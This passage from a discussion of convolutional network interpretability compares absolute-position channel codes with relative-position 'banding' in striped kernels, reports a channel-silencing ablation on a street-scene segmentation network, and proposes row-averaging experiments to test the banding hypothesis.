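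This channel code and the proposed function of banding both turn spatial information into the activity of particular channels, but they preserve different kinds of information. Islam and colleagues studied absolute position, such as an object in the upper left of the frame, and deliberately left relative position aside. The striped kernels compare one row with another, which concerns relative position. If a photograph is cropped so that the horizon moves from the middle to the top, its absolute position changes, but the sky is still above the grass. A network could have both kinds of information, and the padding would supply much of the absolute kind whether or not the kernels had stripes.

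Islam and colleagues also silenced channels to test whether a network relies on them, a kind of test that is missing for banding. They used a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each channel's average changed when the image was flipped left to right. Silencing the 500 most sensitive channels lowered the network's score from 74.0% to 64.7%, while silencing 500 random ones lowered it only to 70.5%. The network evidently relied on the channels that distinguish left from right.

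A similar test could remove the vertical order from a trained network with stripes. Replacing every row of a last-layer kernel with the average of its rows would keep the unit's input channels but remove its sensitivity to vertical order. Averaging the columns should change a banded kernel very little, and random changes of the same size as the row averaging would provide a baseline. If the hypothesis is right, row averaging should cause errors mainly in classes that depend on vertical layout. Training a network from the start with the rows constrained to be equal would show whether it can recover the vertical information in other ways, such as through the padding.
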